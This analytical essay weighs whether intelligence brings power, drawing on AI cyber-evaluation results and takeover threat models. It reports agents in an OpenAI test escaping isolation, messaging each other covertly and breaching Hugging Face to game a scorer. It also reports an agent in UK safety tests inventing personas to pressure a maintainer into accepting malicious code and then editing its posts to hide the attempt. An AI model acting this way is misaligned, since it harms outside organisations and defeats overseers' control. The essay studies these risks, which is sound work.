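The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview finished all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

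In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But the later version also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it.

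Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview started with the same access and could each use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so the six extra steps Mythos Preview completed came from the model itself. Part of the gain may be knowledge of software that it picked up in training, but this is still one of the clearer examples of a better reasoner getting further from the same position.

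Using more computing power also helps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which describes both simulations, compared seven models and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore added about the same number of steps, much as each tenfold increase in precision added the same number of pinball bounces. An attacker with a weaker model can partly make up for it by spending more on computing power, but the cost rises about tenfold with each such gain.

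In both simulations, the model starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody is defending the network, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

A simple model shows why alarms matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability q of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who otherwise keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

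p / (p + q − pq)

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Defenders notice no failures | They notice one in ten | They notice half | They notice all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 30% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | 100% | 94% | 75% | 60% |

If nobody notices failed attempts, an unskilled attacker is as likely to get in eventually as a skilled one, but needs more tries. Alert defenders lower every attacker's chance of success, but they make skill matter much more because attackers can no longer make up for a lack of it by trying again and again. Simulations without defenders therefore leave out the conditions in which better reasoning would make the most difference.

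Models have improved since these tests. In September 2026, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular did the tests with OpenAI. The result confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol was well short of what is possible, but the 140 challenges that GPT-6 Astra failed don't show how much more could be achieved, since some may need a better model and others more time.

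### Twelve hundred agents and a misread test

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and got online. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained unauthorized access to parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

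OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had six days on site and relied on AI to read most of the very long transcripts, so the counts are approximate. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

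The agents' recorded reasoning suggests they wanted a passing score. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use couldn't give them what they needed. They had already worked out the hidden strings by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. Neither account describes a plan to gain money or lasting power.

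The agents were wrong about the scorer. They had read a public description of ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version checked only whether the string was correct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did everything "for no improvement on evaluation score". OpenAI says in its technical report that the group completed its objectives, but that can be true only of intermediate ones, such as gaining access.

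So the agents were very effective at getting into computers, but this did not get them the better score they were trying to achieve. They could tell immediately whether each attempt at access had worked, but not whether the access was bringing them closer to that score. One fact about OpenAI's scorer would have helped them more than all the access they gained. A better reasoner might have given more weight to the possibility that OpenAI had changed the public version, but would still have needed evidence about the real scorer to be sure.

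### Reasoning, numbers and access

Reasoning ability clearly contributed to the attack. The agents found security flaws that nobody had reported before and combined them. Weaker models probably could not have done this, however many were used, because adding agents doesn't help if none of them can recognise a flaw. Two years before its April tests, AISI found that the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks.

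But numbers helped a great deal too. Suppose a useful discovery is so hard that each agent has a 1 in 500 chance of making it. A single agent will almost certainly miss it, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 makes it is

1 − (1 − 1/500)^1,200 ≈ 91%

A message board lets all the agents benefit from a lucky discovery that would otherwise help only the agent that made it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. In some experiments, an agent risked ruining its own task to find out something for the others. A lone agent would gain nothing from an experiment that ended its run, but in the group, agents with little of their budget left often volunteered or gave in to pressure to take that risk.

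The group also wasted much of its effort, as agents duplicated and disrupted one another's work. One agent complained on the message board that others had ignored its requests to pause. Because of this waste, useful work didn't grow in proportion to the number of agents.

Speed also mattered. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, of which Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000. At one minute per action, a person would need about seven 40-hour weeks to take those 17,000, which would give defenders far longer to notice.

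The agents also started from a very favourable position. OpenAI provided their computers and allowed them an unusually large amount of reasoning. It had also switched off safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that running models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make them less than a hundredth as likely to attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym. That difference reflects the models' tendencies rather than their abilities. OpenAI also says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

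Nobody can say what percentage of the result came from each factor, because all these factors were present at once and each probably made the others more useful. A fair test would give one agent the same total computing power as the group, and give a weaker model the same number of agents and the same message board. The investigators couldn't run this test because they had no access to the unreleased model that did most of the work.

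### The maintainer who refused

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs in which AISI had seven models try to solve simulated attacks. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that nobody had approved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of the 43 runs that used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Volunteers and companies use and improve such projects, but a maintainer has to approve each change. The agent looked up the maintainers and invented several people to put pressure on one of them. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that one invented person claimed to have checked the code and found it safe, and another thanked the first for the independent review. When someone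 challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, and the maintainer rejected the code.

The agent could write the code, send it and create as many supporters as it liked, but only a few people could approve the change. It therefore couldn't keep asking until somebody agreed, as it could with a plan made of small requests to strangers. The maintainer also had a reason to look closely and something to lose, unlike most participants in the experiments that measured AI persuasion.

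One refusal is weak evidence that people will generally refuse. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agent that wrote less suspicious code, or approached a tired maintainer, might have succeeded. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent tests of what people will accept. AISI can't yet say how much the agent believed any of it was real.

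The people running the test again provided the access. AISI deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and OpenAI points out that nobody explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the connection. Internet connections are much rarer in tests designed to be sealed. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests and found three cases in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems, after a configuration mistake left the internet open. That figure can't be compared directly with AISI's 10 in 122, because the tests differed and Anthropic counted only successful break-ins.

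### What stolen access can buy

Breaking into a computer is usually a step toward another goal, and the later steps often face limits that mattered little during the break-in. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Most of the orders failed, but about $101 million left the account. The bank recovered $20 million after someone noticed a misspelled name. The other $81 million reached the Philippines, where the thieves had arranged bank accounts months earlier and moved much of the money through casinos. The theft required people in the Philippines as well as access to the bank's computers.

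An attacker can also demand a ransom, but the victim has to agree to pay, and a company with good backups may refuse. An attacker who steals data to sell needs a buyer, and then somebody willing to accept the proceeds when the attacker spends them. Cryptocurrency makes some of these steps easier for an agent without a body, though investigators can often trace the payments and exchanges can freeze them.

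The physical effects of a break-in depend on what equipment is already connected to the network. An attacker who controls a factory's computers can stop a pump or ruin a batch, but can't make the machines produce something they have no tools for. Doing damage is therefore usually easier than building anything. AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system shows that models can complete some attacks of this kind on an undefended target, but it doesn't test what would happen once engineers at a real plant noticed and switched to manual control.

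Computing power is the main exception, because an AI could use a stolen computer without converting it into anything else. But running a large model takes specialised chips, and their owner can switch them off. Any access tends to end when somebody notices it. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, then closed the routes they had used and rebuilt the affected machines. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or data.

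### Defenders with the same tools

Hugging Face used AI to investigate the attack, but the safeguards on commercial models hindered the work because they couldn't distinguish investigating a break-in from committing one. The company therefore ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers to reconstruct what had happened.

Defenders can also use models before an attack. When AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own systems, each model found something worth fixing. A defender usually has better information than an outsider, such as the source code and a map of the network, and has permission to test the systems openly. Fixing one flaw can also block every attacker who planned to use it.

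An attacker may need only one flaw to break in, so a defender has to find nearly all of them. Suppose any of a system's 20 flaws would let an attacker in, and the attacker has a 30% chance of finding each. If the defender fixes none, the attacker almost certainly gets in. If the defender has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each flaw first, the attacker still has a 46% chance of getting in. If the defender's chance is 99% for each flaw, the attacker's falls to 6%. Better reasoning could help the defender get from 90% to 99%, but only if people install the fixes. A hospital may delay them for weeks until it can safely restart its machines.

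The advantage of having the newest model doesn't last long for either side. AISI estimates that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the best models on these tasks in 2025, and that a recent one was four to seven months behind. A defender who gets early access to a new model has roughly that long to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something comparable, and less time if attackers can already use or steal a restricted model.

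## Clever people and powerful people

Good reasoning probably helps more with breaking into computers than with most activities. It may help much less with governing people, since hardly anyone thinks the world's most powerful leaders are also its best reasoners. If better reasoning has rarely brought people power, that is some evidence that it would not make a machine powerful either.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals in many domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that his definition in effect equated intelligence with power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

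That conclusion follows only if we credit Stalin's mind with everything his office let him do. He presumably reasoned about as well in Siberian exile in 1915 as he did in 1937, but he achieved far less in exile. In most of the situations that Legg and Hutter's formula counts, he would have had no party or secret police. Patel's objection works better against anyone who infers how clever an agent is from what it achieves in one favourable position.

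Patel argues that people gain power mainly by having the authority and trust to get others to cooperate. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy are a misleading guide to how people gain power, because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning.

Patel adds that intelligence may do more for a society than for the person who has it. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ correlates only modestly with individual income but strongly with national success. The national correlation is harder to interpret because rich countries also have the schools and health care that raise test scores.

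Patel accepts that an AI could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has. But companies mostly train AI on valuable tasks such as coding, which he thinks are not strongly related to power. Coding may be more closely related to power than he suggests, since agents can use the same skill to break into other people's computers.

### Why cities lack clean water

In his October 2025 essay *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Stanford political scientist Francis Fukuyama applies a similar argument to economic growth. He says that humanity already has more collective brainpower than ever before, so a lack of intelligence can't be what limits growth. Growth depends on making physical objects, and designers have to build something, watch it fail and change it. He thinks the success of software companies has made people forget this, because software can spread without anyone building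 a new device.

Fukuyama's main example comes from an engineer at an AI company who suggested that AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, businesses don't want the streets dug up and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs sell water at extortionate prices and will fight to keep doing so. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

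Some cities have overcome resistance from corrupt staff and powerful people. When Ek Sonn Chan took over Phnom Penh's water authority in 1993, it earned nothing from about 72% of its water, because of leaks, theft and missing bills. By 2008, the figure was about 6%. Ek installed meters, punished corrupt staff and made powerful people pay for their water. So getting things done is partly a skill, and a better reasoner might be better at it. But Ek also had foreign money, the government's support, and a post that let him dismiss staff and cut off customers. An adviser with the same plan but no such post would have had to persuade someone who held one.

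Fukuyama's conclusion about growth also depends on who does the physical work. Binder's estimate that industry could double every year assumes robots with the judgement of ordinary workers. If that estimate is right, Fukuyama could be correct that a lack of cleverness isn't holding growth back and still be wrong to doubt that AI would make growth explosive.

### The Stone Age genius

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, starts from the common claim that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture and electronics. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and the millions of people after her,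 who passed on what they learned. Bob also benefits from banks, the internet and other means of coordinating with strangers.

A 2007 experiment with apes and children supports part of this. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children and the chimpanzees both got around two-thirds right on problems about space, quantities and causes. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children got about three-quarters right and the apes about a third.

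This suggests that humans' early advantage is in learning from others, although older children also surpass apes on the physical problems. It also suggests that solving problems alone may matter less than learning what other people have already worked out. Learning from others is itself a mental ability, so the result doesn't show that mental ability is unimportant.

Grace next argues that even with today's knowledge, geniuses live much like everybody else. Someone twice as clever as any other human wouldn't have technology twice as good, because one person adds almost nothing to the total stock of it. They would only earn more money, and so could buy more of what everyone else can buy.

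Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people took several years to build the first atomic bombs. John von Neumann, reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived, joined the project, but the work still took years. Grace thinks that people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to produce better weapons by itself are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand, because they are comparing one mind with a whole society.

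The Manhattan Project took much more industrial work than thinking. Most of its people built or ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received only about 4% of the money. A much better reasoner might have replaced a large part of the scientific work and still needed the plants. It might also have saved some of the building work, since the project pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once because nobody knew which would succeed.

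Grace allows for one kind of exception. If no human can solve a certain mathematical problem, neither can society as a whole. The first AI to solve it may be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it will have surpassed all of humanity at that task.

Her remaining arguments compare the clever with the less clever directly. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them or obviously control more of the environment, so intelligence doesn't automatically bring control. But elephants gain nothing from ruling gnats, so the comparison is weak evidence of what happens when a cleverer species wants what another has. People and elephants often want the same land, and people usually get it, though Grace would credit human culture and numbers.

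Grace notes that someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, or roughly $200 to $620 per point. She adds that elected representatives are only slightly cleverer than average, and that Mensa, the high-IQ society, isn't a major force in the world. Writers and comedians often get rich by displaying their intelligence, while engineers who use theirs to make decisions get rich less often.

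### Swedish conscripts

Sweden has unusually good data on how intelligence relates to people's careers. For decades the army tested nearly all young men, usually at 18, and researchers can link the scores to their later careers. The written test measured reasoning with words, shapes and technical problems. Psychologists also interviewed the men who scored at least average on the test, and rated their leadership based on traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Both the test and leadership scores ran from 1 to 9.

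*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used these scores to compare politicians with other men. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above average on the written test and members of parliament 0.84, equivalent to IQs of about 110 and 113. Here are some of the average scores.

| Group | Written test | Leadership rating |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
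| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The scores rise with political rank, so Grace's "slightly" is a bit of an understatement. But doctors outscore members of parliament by about half a standard deviation, and economists have high test scores but leadership ratings close to those of councillors. That fits Patel's remark that physicists aren't running the world. The test scores and leadership ratings aren't fully independent, because the psychologists saw each man's test result before the interview.

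Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own siblings to test whether politicians are cleverer simply because they come from privileged families. The gap in test scores between politicians and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the general population, so family background doesn't explain most of the difference. But a man who is cleverer than his brother may also differ from him in other useful ways.

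An advantage of 0.84 standard deviations can look small or large depending on the question. Suppose members of parliament and other people have bell curves of the same width. A person z standard deviations above average then has a chance of being a member that differs from the overall rate by a factor of

e^(0.84z − 0.84²/2)

Sweden has 349 members of parliament, or about one for every 20,000 adults.

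| IQ | Estimated chance of being a member of parliament |
|---|---|
| 70 | 1 in 150,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 115 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 130 | 1 in 5,300 |

Raising someone's IQ from 100 to 130 would make them about five times as likely to be in parliament, if intelligence accounts for the whole difference, but they would still almost certainly not get in. Making people cleverer also doesn't add seats, so it can change who has this kind of power without increasing the total.

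The pattern is similar in business. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied nearly all the men who ran Swedish companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% on the written test, and in the top 5% on a combination of test score, personality rating and height. Yet more than 100 times as many male managers had better combinations than that but didn't run a large company during the seven years of the study. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies receive.

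Patel guesses that extreme power may be even less correlated with abstract intelligence than with height. But Adams and colleagues found that test scores predicted who became a company head better than height did, though personality was the best predictor. Heads of government might be different.

### The highest earners

Researchers disagree about whether intelligence matters less among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), a study of 59,000 Swedish men, found that average test scores rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the men who earned just below them. Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige between doctors, judges, members of parliament and similar professions were unrelated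 to cognitive ability.

Other Nordic data contradict the levelling-off. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a preliminary note on several hundred thousand Finnish men, Terviö (2023) found that scores rose faster near the top of the earnings scale. A later study of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway reports the same pattern, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher than median earners, who scored half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%.

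Nobody has explained the difference, but the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In all three countries, men in the top 1% of earners scored on average roughly one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. Terviö also found that scores varied less among high earners, so low scores were rarer. Very high pay may therefore nearly require a decent score, but it doesn't require an exceptional one.

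These studies can't show the effects of exceptional ability. The highest score on the Swedish test covers the top 4% of men, so a man who barely makes that group gets the same score as the cleverest in a million. The Finnish records also replace most individual wages in the top 1% with a single figure, which hides the difference between a successful dentist and a billionaire.

Income is also an incomplete measure of what people achieve with their intelligence. Terviö mentions a study that found about 7% of Finnish men with the highest spatial scores become inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median. An invention, like Trevithick's steam engine, may be worth far more to other people than to its inventor.

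### Differences larger than any between people

Defenders of the link between intelligence and power reply that all this evidence comes from people, who may differ very little in reasoning ability compared with the range of possible minds. The average doctor and the average member of parliament have similar brains, and a machine could surpass both by much more than they surpass a chimpanzee.

Grace answers that people differ a lot. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91%. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, while the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. She argues that the human range is therefore wide enough for a strong effect of intelligence to show up.

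Chess players differ in how much they have practiced as well as in how well they reason, so this probably exaggerates how much people's reasoning varies. It also measures the range below the best human, whereas the reply is about the range above. Programs have gained hundreds of rating points on the world champion since 1997. Some can now give up a knight at the start and still beat grandmasters in fast games, which no human could do reliably.

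In chess, better reasoning can make up for some missing pieces but not all of them. A program left with only its king will lose to any beginner who has a king and queen and knows the standard method, however far ahead the program can calculate. Grace says she knows of no reason why intelligence should always win out over money, allies and social standing, and nobody knows how large an advantage in chess pieces those would be equivalent to.

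The reply therefore weakens the evidence from income and office but adds no new evidence. If intelligence has a modest effect among people, its effect far above the human level could still be either huge or modest.

### What selection hides

Comparing powerful people only with one another makes intelligence look less important than it is. Suppose success depends equally on reasoning ability and on everything else, such as charm, family and luck, and that reasoning ability is unrelated to the rest. Reasoning ability then has a correlation of 0.71 with success in the whole population, but only 0.30 among the most successful 1%, because people who got there with less ability needed more of the other advantages. A study of presidents could therefore find almost no link between intelligence and success even if an unintelligent person had no chance of becoming president.

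Similar arithmetic weakens Patel's observation that the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. If power and reasoning ability both followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the most powerful of eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average in power. Their expected reasoning ability would be half as far above average, an IQ of about 147, and around six million people would be at least as clever. So we should expect the most powerful person to rank far below the best reasoner, even if reasoning helps a great deal in gaining power.

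This reply is also about reasoning ability, but it doesn't affect all the evidence. Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with everyone else, so selection can't have hidden the difference between the two groups, which was moderate.

### A society of copies

Another reply accepts most of what Grace says about societies but holds that a single AI system could have some of the same advantages, because AI systems can copy themselves and share what they learn. A reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that thousands of nearly identical copies with shared goals could pursue those goals in ways people would struggle to prevent or even detect. Grace herself thinks AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating.

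This argument is about numbers and coordination, not reasoning ability, and it may be the best reason to think AI could be far more powerful than clever individuals have been. A human genius must spend years teaching students, who learn only part of what the genius knows.

Copies also share their mistakes. If a thousand people make estimates with independent errors, averaging the estimates reduces the typical error to about 3% of one person's. If a thousand copies make estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 71% of one copy's, and adding more copies hardly helps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated on a large scale while acting on the same wrong belief about how OpenAI would score them.

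Copies also don't automatically have the authority that Patel describes. They can trust one another without persuasion, but people still own the land, the factories and the computers the copies run on. Grace points out that a person's power depends on whether others employ them, listen to them and recognise their rights, and people may choose not to do the same for machines. She adds that some knowledge isn't written down, because people pick it up by copying habits or working in a factory someone else designed.

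### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that small groups can sometimes take over large societies without being vastly superior. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo argued that each had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the region at the start, and had only somewhat better technology and cunning. They also weren't united, since Cortés had to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him.

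| Conquest | European force | Local allies | Did disease favour the Europeans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 at first, about 900 at the final siege | Tens of thousands | Yes |
| Pizarro in Peru, 1532–1533 | 168 when he captured the emperor | Several peoples who resented Inca rule | Probably, though historians disagree |
| Afonso in the Indian Ocean, 1507–1515 | About 1,000 at Malacca | Some, including at Goa | No |

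Historians object that the forces weren't small. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* argues that the popular story of a handful of adventurers comes partly from the conquistadors' own reports, in which they exaggerated their role to win rewards from the king. Most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital were local people, above all from Tlaxcala, the Aztecs' old enemy. In 1520, smallpox killed much of the city's population, including the emperor who had driven the Spanish out a few months earlier. The Incas had just fought a civil war, which may have begun because an epidemic killed their emperor. After readers pressed him about disease, Kokotajlo added the caveat that such takeovers are possible at least in times of chaos and disruption.

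The allies' role doesn't fully refute his argument. Cortés arrived with no allies in Mexico, recruited an army there, and ended up ruling the people who had fought for him. An AI might also look for allies instead of fighting everyone at once. But the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to attack the Aztecs, and Cortés couldn't have recruited them if the empire had been popular.

Afonso de Albuquerque's conquests in Asia are the best evidence that a small force can win without help from disease, because Europe and Asia had exchanged diseases for centuries. His ships carried heavy guns, and he took ports rather than the large kingdoms behind them. Historians such as Camilla Townsend think technology also played a large part in the conquest of Mexico, where the Spanish had steel weapons, horses and ships that could bring reinforcements.

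The conquerors need not have been better reasoners than the people they defeated. Their cunning came partly from experience, since the Spanish had spent decades conquering Caribbean islands, and Pizarro knew how Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor. The Incas apparently knew nothing about it. The comparison therefore supports the view that modest advantages in technology, information and timing can bring enormous power, but it provides very little evidence about reasoning ability.

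It also leaves out the expeditions that failed. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men and much the same technology as Cortés, and only four reached Mexico. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. To estimate how often a small force with modest advantages succeeds, someone would have to count all the attempts, including the little-known ones.

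## What models of AI catastrophe assume about intelligence

Most threat models of AI catastrophe, which are step-by-step accounts of how the harm could come about, lead to a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. These threat models differ greatly in how much they rely on intelligence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an AI could gain power because it is far better than people at tasks that bring power, because a great many AI systems cooperate, or because people hand power over. Doubts about how much raw intelligence can achieve matter much more if the AI has to outwit everyone than if people give it what it needs.

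### An AI that outwits everyone

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these superpowers if it is far better than people at that task. Bostrom argues that an AI that could only improve its own intelligence could acquire the other five by doing so. In his takeover scenario, the AI starts this way, then plans in secret while pretending to cooperate, and acts openly once nobody can stop it.

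The list moves the argument from reasoning to power. Strategy depends mostly on reasoning, but a persuader also needs an audience, a researcher needs a laboratory and a business needs customers. An AI doesn't acquire any of these just by becoming a better reasoner.

Bostrom gives an example, taken from Yudkowsky, of how an AI could use other people's hands and equipment. The AI works out how to design proteins, emails the DNA sequences to companies that will make them, and pays someone to mix the results or tricks them into it. The proteins assemble themselves into a simple machine that builds better machines. But the plan assumes that the new proteins will work with hardly any experiments, and findings in biology and chemistry so far give little reason to expect that.

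Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares tell a longer story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. Prediction is clearly part of reasoning. Steering could mean choosing the best available action, which is also reasoning, or achieving the outcome, which depends on what actions are available.

In the story, a company trains an AI called Sable, which hides its aims and copies itself onto computers the company doesn't control. It acquires money and gets people to work for it, then releases an engineered virus that gives many people cancer. The survivors need AI to find treatments and replace the missing workers, so they give it more computers and robots, until it no longer needs people.

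At each stage, Sable gains power by obtaining something that already exists, such as chips, money or a laboratory, from the people who own it, rather than by thought alone. The early stages resemble what AI agents did in 2026, when they broke into real systems and cooperated without permission. The virus is the least convincing stage, because Sable has to get a complicated biological effect right with few chances to test it.

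Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this story. They claim to know only how the contest would end, just as a spectator can predict that the best chess program will beat a human without predicting any of its moves.

### Skills that bring power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning and communicating, and explicitly excludes "achieving objectives". His argument relies instead on *advanced capability*, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering and persuasion. His argument also assumes that the AI makes plans and understands how power would help it carry them out.

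Carlsmith considers only AI that is good at tasks that bring power, so he doesn't have to show that better reasoning always brings power. But people gain power from these tasks partly because of the positions they hold. A general with an army gains more from brilliant strategy than a prisoner does. An AI could outperform the best humans at every task on Carlsmith's list and still depend on people to carry out its plans.

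That problem comes up again in the fifth of his six premises. He argues that, by 2070, people will be able to build such systems (65%), will have strong incentives to do so (80%), and will find it much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do (40%). Some systems will then seek power in ways that cause great damage (65%), this will grow until humanity has permanently lost power (40%), and the loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%). Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the overall estimate is

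0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Someone who thinks that materials, time and human resistance would usually stop the AI might lower the fifth figure from 40% to 10%, which would reduce the total to about 1.3%. If nothing could stop the AI, the total would be about 13%. Different views of how much intelligence can achieve could therefore change the estimate about tenfold, but even the lower figure is a risk that most people would want to reduce. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

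### Numbers, robots and trust

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI wouldn't need to be smarter than people. Training a model takes vastly more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. Invented numbers can illustrate how such a figure arises. If training takes 10³¹ calculations and each copy needs 10¹⁵ a second, the number of copies is

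10³¹ / (10¹⁵ × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 300 million

If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, there would be only 3 million.

Karnofsky argues that even without bodies, the copies could earn money, find human allies and secure places to run their computers where people couldn't easily switch them off. Until they have such a place, they run on a company's computers, and the difficult step in this threat model is gaining control of those computers. Grace points out that the danger also depends on how much of the AI systems' total thinking goes into taking over the world, and most of them might be busy with the work people gave them.

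In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, AI gains power through faster AI research and human trust as well as intelligence. AI systems at a fictional American company take over most of its AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. In one of the two endings, the US government fears falling behind China, so it gives the AI a large role in the economy and the armed forces. People help build robot factories under the AI's direction. A few years later, the AI uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone because it no longer needs people.

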